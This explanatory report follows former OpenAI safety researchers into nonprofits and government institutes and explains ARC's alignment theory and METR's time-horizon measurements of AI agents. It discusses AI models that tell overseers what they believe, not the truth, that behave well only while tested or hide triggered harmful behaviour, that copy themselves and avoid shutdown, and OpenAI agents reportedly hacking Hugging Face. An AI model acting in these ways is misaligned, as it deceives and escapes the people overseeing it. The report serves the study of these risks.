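# Former OpenAI researchers in AI safety nonprofits and government institutes

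## Who left OpenAI and where they went

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has since its early years employed researchers to work out how very capable AI systems might cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. Many of those researchers have left since 2020. Some founded or joined rival AI companies, the largest of which is Anthropic. Others, with far less funding, founded nonprofits that study, test, forecast or audit AI, or joined institutes that the American and British governments set up to examine it.

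### Why OpenAI employed safety researchers

Eleven people, including Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever, founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. In its 2016 and 2017 tax filings, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", free from any need to make money. A charity, OpenAI Foundation, now controls a commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC.

OpenAI aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the charter, it also commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe. It explains that it is building AGI despite its worries because it has to be at the cutting edge to influence the outcome, and "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Researchers who later left to do policy and safety work from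 outside were acting as if that claim was wrong, or at least might be.

They worried most that such systems might escape human control, as Goldman (2024) explains in *Exodus at OpenAI*. The technical side of the problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the frontier companies (those that train some of the world's most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) still have no clear method for training models that reliably pursue their developers' goals. The feared result is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against human interests. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a stricter definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be either extremely costly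 or impossible.

Goldman reports that in 2024 three of the best-known AI researchers, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought the worry about AGI was overhyped and AGI itself was decades away. But people whose main concern was AGI developed some of the most effective ways of stopping today's chatbots from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons, so a company with no interest in distant risks would still have had reason to employ them.

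### The departures

The first large group left around the end of 2020. On December 29 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" for a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". The project was Anthropic. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* names Tom Brown, the engineer who led work on the language model GPT-3, and Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, among its early staff; all but one of the people publicly listed there had worked at OpenAI. The founders had reportedly worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without sufficient safeguards (Fortune, 2025). The forecast about product development proved wrong, and by June 2026 Anthropic was a $965 billion company preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune,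 2026).

Paul Christiano left separately in January 2021. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and done foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer when comparing its outputs. Asked in *AMA* that spring whether his exit was related to the others, Christiano said he mainly wanted to work on more theoretical questions, for which he thought OpenAI was not the best place. He would probably have left sooner if the departure of Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, had not left him managing the alignment team. But he said the timing was "definitely not a complete coincidence", because many of the people he talked to had gone and he had less to gain by staying. He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do applied alignment work. His resignation was hardly a protest, and later ones were not necessarily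 protests either.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Altman. Almost the whole staff signed an open letter supporting him, and the company rehired him within days. Three board members who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher on OpenAI's governance staff, told Goldman that this "sort of sealed the deal" for him. He had no access to what happened behind the scenes, and he already had doubts about the company's culture.

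The largest losses came in 2024. William Saunders left in February and Kokotajlo in April. OpenAI also fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for leaking information, according to Fortune (2024). In May Sutskever, by then chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned on the same day. They had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on ways to control AI systems more capable than all humans together. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and complained that the team had too few resources and too little say over the company's work. The Information reported that OpenAI dissolved the team and absorbed what was left into its research division. Some members continued similar projects elsewhere in the company. In October Miles Brundage left after six years, and the AGI Readiness team he had led broke up and its members moved to other teams, according to Fortune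 (2024).

OpenAI has continued to both hire and lose safety researchers. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left in July 2026, when the company put its safety teams under a vice president who also runs research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counts this as the second such merger in less than two years. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents came to hack the software company Hugging Face that summer. They say they were fired because of their dealings with outside safety organizations, particularly METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI denies this and says all three broke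 its rules on sensitive information more than once. Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute.

### How many left in 2024

The most quoted figure for the 2024 exits, that "nearly half" of OpenAI's AGI safety staff left, comes from one person, Kokotajlo. In an interview that Goldman published on August 26, 2024, he said that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained, which makes about 14 departures, or 47%. Kokotajlo had left four months earlier, so he was presumably relying on his memory and on friends who were still there. Goldman names ten people who had left, which supports a good part of the count. OpenAI sent her a general defence of its safety record, and the part she quotes doesn't include a number.

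Kokotajlo's estimate is probably about right for the small group he had in mind, which excluded people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. Later reports left out this distinction. A month later, Fortune (2024) attributed to him the claim that half of the company's "AI safety staff" had left.

Few OpenAI employees left overall. For Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low*, Live Data Technologies traced the 702 people who had signed the letter supporting Altman and found that 41 of them, about 6%, had changed employers by September 2024. The comparison with the AGI safety group is rough, because public career data lag behind events and many of the prominent people who left had never signed the letter. Even so, the gap between 6% and the safety group's 47% is too wide to be explained by ordinary turnover. OpenAI also grew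 from about 770 employees to 1,700 over the same months, so on these figures the safety group shrank from around 4% of the staff to 1%, unless OpenAI hired replacements whom Kokotajlo did not count.

His numbers do not explain why people left. He told Goldman that he could not speak for all of them, but he described "people sort of individually giving up", not an organized walkout.

### Where they went

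Many of them went to a competitor. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to "continue the superalignment mission", he wrote in a post that Fortune (2024) quoted. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and researcher Steven Bills moved there too, according to Sherwood News. Collin Burns also joined Anthropic, starting in December 2024 according to MeriTalk. Sutskever founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence, and raised $1 billion. These are five of the ten people Goldman named, and all five are at AI companies founded by former OpenAI staff, which can be called spin-out labs.

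Researchers left for nonprofits and government institutes over a longer period. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 and at first worked there alone. In April 2024 he joined the leadership of the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a year later. Irving joined its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Beth Barnes built a testing group inside ARC that became METR. Kokotajlo went into forecasting, and Brundage went into auditing AI companies.

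| Person | Role at OpenAI | Left | Later organization | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Safety researcher, ran the alignment team before Christiano | Before 2021 | Google DeepMind, then UK AISI | Alignment research, later for government |
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | 2020 | Anthropic | Runs a frontier company |
| Paul Christiano | Head of alignment research | 2021 | ARC, then US AISI/CAISI | Alignment theory, then government testing of models |
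| Beth Barnes | Alignment researcher | By 2022 | ARC, then METR | Tests of what AI models can do |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | 2024 | AI Futures Project | Forecasts of AI development |
| Jan Leike | Co-head of superalignment | 2024 | Anthropic | Alignment research inside a company |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder, chief scientist | 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | Runs an AI company |
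| Collin Burns | Safety researcher | 2024 | Anthropic, then briefly CAISI | Company research, then a government post |
| Miles Brundage | Head of AGI Readiness | 2024 | AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute | Audits of AI companies |

Several of these people have moved between companies and outside bodies more than once. The US Commerce Department picked Burns to direct CAISI in 2026 but chose someone else while he was still settling in, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. People have also moved from the outside bodies into OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Wang led a team at UK AISI before she returned to the company in 2025, and that Balesni was a founding member of Apollo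 Research, which studies misaligned AI.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how many of OpenAI's former safety staff went to companies, nonprofits, government or independent work. The known cases are prominent people, and they overrepresent those who founded an organization or quit in public, because a quiet move to a university or a long break seldom makes the news. The proportions in the table are therefore weak evidence of the proportions among everyone who left.

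### The race effect and the question of an offset

In its charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The company principles that Altman (2026) set out in *Our principles* do not include this promise. Altman writes only that OpenAI may at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before it goes further.

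The race effect is how much one more competitor speeds up AI development or reduces safety effort. Suppose a company would have tested a new model for a month, but tests it for nine days because a rival is about to release its own. The three lost weeks are part of the rival's race effect, and so is any speedup in the release of later models. An organization offsets the spin-out labs' race effect if it lowers risk by at least as much as that effect raises it. This is hard to do, and an organization can do a great deal of good without achieving it.

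Some former OpenAI staff have added to the competition by founding AI companies, while others have tried to make AI safer from outside those companies. Whether the second group's work offsets the added competition depends on how much risk each safety organization has removed and what the AI companies would have done without it.

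## The Alignment Research Center and its theoretical work

Christiano announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on April 27, 2021, according to EA Forum (2021), about three months after he left OpenAI to work on more theoretical questions. ARC expected ordinary machine learning methods to produce badly misaligned systems if companies scaled them up far enough. Nobody could test this in 2021, because no system was capable enough. So ARC worked mostly on paper, looking for alignment methods that should keep working at any level of capability. ARC says its researchers are dissatisfied with any algorithm if they can tell a plausible story about how it eventually breaks down. This lets them consider many ideas quickly without building them, but they admit they may miss methods that would work on realistic models. This work needs little computing power, so a small nonprofit could do it as well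 as a company could.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has stayed very small. It lists five full-time researchers (Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer) and one person in operations. Hilton also came from OpenAI, where he worked on training from human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability (the study of how a network's internal workings produce its outputs), according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. He ran ARC until Christiano, who had left for a government post, announced his return as executive director in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Hilton is now vice president of research. Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, who co-wrote some of the work described below, are no longer on the staff list. METR is now a separate organization.

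The British government helped fund ARC's main paper of 2026 through the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. The paper does not give the amount. Geoffrey Irving, now at the institute, commented on a draft.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), ARC's first report, is about how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when people cannot check the answer. It introduces the problem with a story about an AI system that runs a vault containing a diamond and full of cameras, sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. Another part searches for actions after which the forecast shows the diamond still in view.

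The search might find actions that stop a thief, or actions that let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. Both outcomes look the same on video, and the actions may be too complicated for a person to follow. But to forecast the video correctly, the predictor probably has to represent what happens to the diamond somewhere in its internal numbers. This knowledge is "latent" because nobody knows how to extract it from those numbers.

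The obvious remedy is to train a second model, the reporter, which takes in the predictor's internal numbers and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People watch many videos, answer the question wherever they are confident, and train the reporter to give the same answers. But two very different reporters would pass this training. One translates the predictor's knowledge into plain language. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers accordingly.

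| What happens | Answer from the translating reporter | Answer from the human-simulating reporter | Answer from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, and visible on camera | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Diamond stolen, and missing on camera | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Diamond stolen, with a picture in front of the camera | Stolen | Safe | Safe |

The reporters differ only in the last case, which is the one that matters. If the training data omits such cases, nothing in it favours the translator. Including them is worse, because the simulator matches the person's wrong answer. Scott Alexander makes the same point about chatbots in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, arguing that training on human judgments does not favour true answers over answers the questioner believes are true.

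Christiano, Cotra and Xu treated the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a plausible world in which the strategy yields the wrong reporter. The builder then revises the strategy or drops it. If the builder gives the people who label the videos more time and AI assistants to help them see through harder tricks, the breaker replies that some tricks will still be too hard for them, and that the reporter can learn to simulate these better-informed people instead. If the builder next penalizes complicated or slow reporters, hoping that honest translation is the simpler job, the breaker imagines a predictor that does not represent the world in human terms. It might track something like atoms, with nothing inside it that corresponds to "diamond". Translating from that could take more computation than simulating a person watching a video.

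The report calls the last difficulty ontology identification, and the builder never overcame it. ARC then offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies. In the first round, it assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. A prize did not mean a proposal worked. ARC had already published counterexamples to several ideas that its report had not discussed.

This game is hard to win because the breaker needs only one plausible story and doesn't have to show that it is likely. No known strategy rules out a simulator, but nobody has shown that ordinary training would produce one.

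### Explanations that fall short of proof

The two reporters give the same answers for different reasons, and ARC's next idea was to focus on those reasons. If someone could write down why the predictor normally predicts that the diamond will be visible, namely that the diamond is there, they could raise an alarm whenever it made that prediction for another reason. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

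ARC's theoretical work requires a precise notion of an explanation. A mathematical proof would do, but proving anything useful about a large neural network is hopeless in practice. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for something weaker, starting from a habit of mathematicians and physicists. When mathematicians and physicists know how likely two events are but nothing about how they are related, they assume the events are independent and multiply the probabilities. They revise the estimate if they later notice a connection.

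If someone flips three fair coins, x, y and z, let A be the event that x and y both land heads, and B the event that x and z both do. Each has a probability of 1/4, so treating them as independent gives a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 that both happen. The correct probability is 1/8, because A and B both happen exactly when all three coins land heads. The missing 1/16 is the covariance of A and B, the amount by which the chance of both happening exceeds the product of their separate chances, and it arises because A and B share coin x. An argument that includes this covariance corrects the estimate to 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8 without any coin flips. Neural networks have many such shared inputs, since each number in one layer feeds into many numbers in the next.

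Christiano, Neyman and Xu's main example is twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, so treating the two numbers as independent gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² pairs. One correction is that if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Together, the corrections they knew of raise the estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning at first wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, until someone notices that one number in each pair must be even.

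They wanted a program, called a heuristic estimator, that does this in general. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no result until it receives a complete proof, a heuristic estimator would always give a best guess and revise it as arguments came in. They listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, such as ignoring irrelevant arguments and never contradicting a proof it has received, but they knew of no estimator with all six. They also did not expect every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth. If two correlations cancel out, accounting for only one of them makes the estimate worse.

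### How an estimate could reveal a failure that no test has shown

Safety testers usually run a model many times and count the failures. This works poorly for failures that are very rare but catastrophic. A model might handle far more requests in public use than in testing, or someone might search for the one prompt that makes it fail. A deceptive model might also behave well until it sees signs that nobody is testing it.

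*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how structure could help. In it, a hypothetical program labels a model's output catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸. Testers would need around 10¹⁸ random inputs to measure that directly, but they could measure the three conditions separately with about three million.

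The estimate in this example holds only if the three conditions are independent. If one hidden trigger sets off all three, as coin x helps set off both A and B, the true rate could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A model with a concealed harmful behavior would have this kind of trigger. Finding such shared causes is therefore most of the difficulty, and is harder than multiplying the probabilities.

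The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to find explanations of a neural network's behavior automatically. Winer describes the intended process in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Software would monitor a model during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. An estimator would use these records to calculate how often the model will fail catastrophically, and the developer would then train the model to reduce that rate. People would not need to understand the explanation, which could be as large as the network itself. Most interpretability research, by contrast, tries to give people a partial understanding of a network.

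### Results from 2024 to 2026

ARC first tried rare-event estimation on real language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Hilton, 2024), which used three small models with one, two and four layers. The researchers fed the models eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or snippets of computer code, and tried to estimate how often each model would choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). They ran about 4.3 billion samples to measure the true frequencies, then picked tokens that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would nearly always have returned zero.

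Two of the methods searched for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrected for the bias this introduced. A third, based on the presumption of independence, split the model's final internal state on each sample into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. All three methods beat plain sampling, but ARC's independence method did worse than both search methods.

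Wu and Hilton still thought the losing approach, estimating an output's probability without searching for inputs that produce it, was worth pursuing. Developers already search for bad inputs and train on them, a method called adversarial training, but it fails when the bad inputs are too hard to find. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function designed to be infeasible to reverse. Searching for an input that gives a chosen output would fail, but anyone can estimate the chance of that output by treating the function as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest outputs, search often finds no triggering input and so gives an estimate of zero. Methods that treat uncorrelated parts as independent tend to overestimate, because uncorrelated quantities can still be related. Both papers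 concern single tokens from small models, a much simpler case than an AI agent carrying out a harmful plan.

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton said the team moved to simpler networks and more basic theory after the 2024 paper. That theory includes the "no-coincidence principle", which holds that if a computation does something that would be extremely unlikely according to a heuristic argument, there is a reason for it. ARC's whole plan depends on this principle, because it relies on estimators that use such explanations.

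ARC turned the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are circuits whose input can always be worked out from their output. A reversible circuit with 60-bit inputs and outputs has about a trillion inputs that end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, about a million of those will give an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so it would be an astonishing coincidence if none did. ARC conjectured that some fast checking program accepts a short explanation for every circuit where none do, whatever its size, and accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for a version about neural networks. They showed that very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs if the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero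 over bell-curve inputs. Such networks could therefore replace random circuits in the conjecture. This result makes the question about neural networks better posed but does not settle it.

ARC's main goal since 2025 has been what it calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, for any type of network there should be an algorithm that, given a short explanation of a specific network, estimates that network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not managed to define formally. Winer's informal version is that the algorithm must never assume that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has seen. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Random sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for those outputs, and a default guess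 of zero, would count the hundred and use zero for all the rest. This caution is useful because sampling would give a misleading estimate for a model that behaves well only when tested.

The most developed result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is one of the simplest neural networks: each number in a layer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, passed through a simple function. The networks in the paper were untrained, with random weights. The algorithm estimates a network's average output by carrying a statistical summary from layer to layer, instead of running inputs through the network. The summary starts with averages and adds covariances, the same correction as in the coin example. It can also include similar terms for groups of three or four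 numbers. Each addition makes the estimate more accurate in a wide enough network but takes more computation.

On networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers the advantage fell to a factor of between 10 and 100, and with eight the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved, under some technical conditions, that for a fixed number of layers the advantage grows in proportion to the width. Large language models are much wider than 256 neurons, which should help, but they are also much deeper. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, but most of the running time goes to parts of the algorithm that add little to that count.

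ARC's algorithm also did well at estimating the probability of rare events. With a budget equal to 5,695 samples, sampling is useless for anything much rarer than one in 5,695. The algorithm had a typical error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, and it was more accurate than every alternative ARC tried until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer. This is the result hoped for in the 2024 paper, though it was achieved on a far easier kind of network.

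The estimates were less successful for training. The researchers used them to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate one 16 neurons wide, without showing it any samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than the ordinary method. They suggested that this was because the guarantees hold for random networks, and a network stops being random as it learns. This limitation matters more than the factor of 1,000 because every useful AI model is a trained network. In 2025 Neyman and colleagues reported "substantial progress" on two-layer networks with one trained layer, but they had not fully solved the problem.

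A four-layer network in these experiments has about 330,000 weights, while Christiano writes of explaining models with trillions. On turning structure into advice for an estimator, Winer says ARC does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag". ARC has spent little time on real-world data or on deciding what behaviour to train for. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part that would answer the question about the diamond, is mostly on hold, and Winer doubts that anyone at ARC can explain in detail how it would work. ARC has announced a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd for outsiders to improve its algorithms for random networks, the problem it understands best.

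### Whether the theory can arrive in time

Critics have said from the start that ARC's research is too slow. According to a line quoted in *ELK shaving*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI catastrophe, thought that Christiano's "incredibly complicated schemes have no chance of working in real life" before Google's DeepMind destroys the world. A milder critic, commenting on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, liked the ideas but wanted a less ambitious programme that would test and improve the assumptions other interpretability researchers make, rather than seek a universal theory. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda since the work on heuristic explanations began.

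In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano responds to the complaint about time. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If they do, he expects other safety work to provide months or years of extra time, much of which people will spend dealing with emergencies. He therefore thinks someone should already be working on a backup plan. He also wants AI systems to do more of ARC's mathematics and is hiring someone to lead that effort. This could help a great deal, although the same AI progress shortens the time available.

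Even if ARC finishes in time, the method may not scale. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations of large networks exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding one would not be far harder than training the network. He hopes that gradient descent, the automatic process that adjusts a network's weights during training, could also find explanations. The former ARC researcher David Matolcsi has written a series of posts on the obstacles to this. One of them, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, includes a case for optimism. Many similar objections would seem to show that gradient descent could never learn facts about the world, yet it does. The analogy is encouraging, but it gives little indication of how hard finding explanations would be, which is what Christiano is unsure about.

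Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Counting smaller benefits as well, he estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. That would be a remarkable effect for six people to have, but the estimate is a guess by ARC's own head in a post advertising jobs there, and nothing ARC has published so far could confirm it. If it is right, ARC could offset the risk that the spin-out labs add by intensifying the AI race only if that added risk is no more than 0.4 percentage points. Christiano also sees a significant chance that, if ARC's approach is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

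In the discussion below the post, he also concedes it is fairly likely that existing methods could in principle work all the way to superhuman AI, but that AI takes over anyway because companies apply them badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. A better theory would do little to help a company that already neglects the methods it has.

No frontier company appears to use ARC's estimators to train or test its models, and probably none could yet, because the estimators work well only on untrained networks. If ARC extends them to trained networks, it will need the companies' help. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's weights could hide its workings in the same way, inspecting the finished model would not be enough. A company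 would have to run ARC's software throughout training, and Neyman and colleagues expect that finding an explanation of the network's behavior could take as much computation as the training itself.

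## How METR measures what AI systems can do

ARC had a second team, whose work depended much less on theory. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, began building it in 2022 to test whether existing AI models could do dangerous things. In December 2023 it became independent as METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, an interview with Daniel Filan, she said its mission was to "have the world not be taken by surprise by dangerous AI stuff happening".

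Testing a model can give a company, a government or the public a reason to demand better safeguards, but it does not make the model safer unless somebody acts on the results. METR's effect on risk therefore depends on how accurate its measurements are and on who has promised to respond to them.

### From a feared catastrophe to a test

METR starts from a threat model, a story about how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. In one, a model copies itself onto other computers and keeps running there against its developer's wishes. METR's researchers work out what the model would have to do, such as finding criminals who will rent it servers while the government tries to prevent this. They then write tasks that need similar skills but are safe, legal and repeatable. This makes the tasks less realistic, since nobody can let a model deal with real criminals. Barnes told Filan that the most realistic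 test might be a task lasting several weeks and using thousands or tens of thousands of dollars of computing. Shorter tasks are cheaper, and METR can run more of them, so the results depend less on chance.

Barnes prefers whole tasks to exam questions because models have different strengths from people. A medical exam gives a fair idea of how good a doctor someone will be, but it predicts much less about a model. Tasks can also mislead, even when people do them. An Anthropic engineer who tried one of METR's tasks spent the whole time on an ambitious idea that failed, and got no score.

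OpenAI gave the team access to GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The team tested whether the model could gather money and computing power, copy itself and avoid shutdown. OpenAI reported that the model was ineffective at these tasks, though the team had tested an earlier version than the one OpenAI released.

A model that fails a test may still succeed once someone finds a better prompt or gives it better tools. METR had forecast how often the public would get GPT-4 to do things that the testers had thought it couldn't, and the actual number was at the low end of its forecast. This is reassuring about GPT-4, but Barnes said METR still had no systematic way to be confident that it hadn't missed a way to get more out of a model.

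### How the time horizon works

By 2025 models were mastering new benchmarks so quickly that it was hard to compare an old model with a recent one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring them all by human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It does not depend on how long the model takes. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

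METR first collected 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take people up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Most of the rest were software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, such as fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes about nine minutes. Seven were machine learning research problems that take eight hours each.

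METR then timed more than 800 attempts at the tasks by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person finishes in 2 hours and another in 8, the length is 4 hours, the square root of 2 × 8. METR had no usable times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

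Next, each model tried each task about eight times, with software that let it run commands and see the results. METR counted every run as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to this decline:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls each time t doubles. METR fits h and β to the model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so p is 1/2.

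Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is p = 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. For the 80% horizon, the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing this by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about one-fifth of 4 hours, or 48 minutes.

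| Task length | Compared with the 4-hour horizon | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 2.31 doublings shorter | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 doubling shorter | 65% |
| 4 hours | Equal | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 doubling longer | 35% |
| 16 hours | 2 doublings longer | 23% |

Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real models, whose 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of a full working day is therefore fairly reliable only on tasks of an hour or two. The example model's 99% horizon, read from its curve, is 71 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

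The choice of curve matters most for tasks much longer or shorter than the horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a model that has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work in a task, like a radioactive atom's chance of decaying. With a 50% horizon of 4 hours, such a model would succeed on only 6% of 16-hour tasks, but its 80% horizon would be about 77 minutes, which is longer than METR's curve would give.

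A 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and a model's chance of success can vary from one task to another. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What METR has found

In the 2025 paper, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Models also became much better at recovering from mistakes. Of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed. The later model o1 did this in 2 of 32 failures, though in 16 it gave up too early.

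In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. With the original tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so the new tasks explain only part of the speedup. They made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%.

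| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

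The first four rows are the January estimates. In March METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The upper end of Mythos Preview's interval is more than six times the lower end.

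METR's newest results, which add much longer tasks, came out on November 20 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, from The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR expected models to manage a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend continued for another two to four years, but on the new figures it took 20 months.

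Progress has not slowed as some expected. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their computing on reinforcement learning and could no longer increase it so quickly. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is a little longer than the 89 days METR had measured since 2024, but the tasks have changed, so the difference may not reflect a real slowdown.

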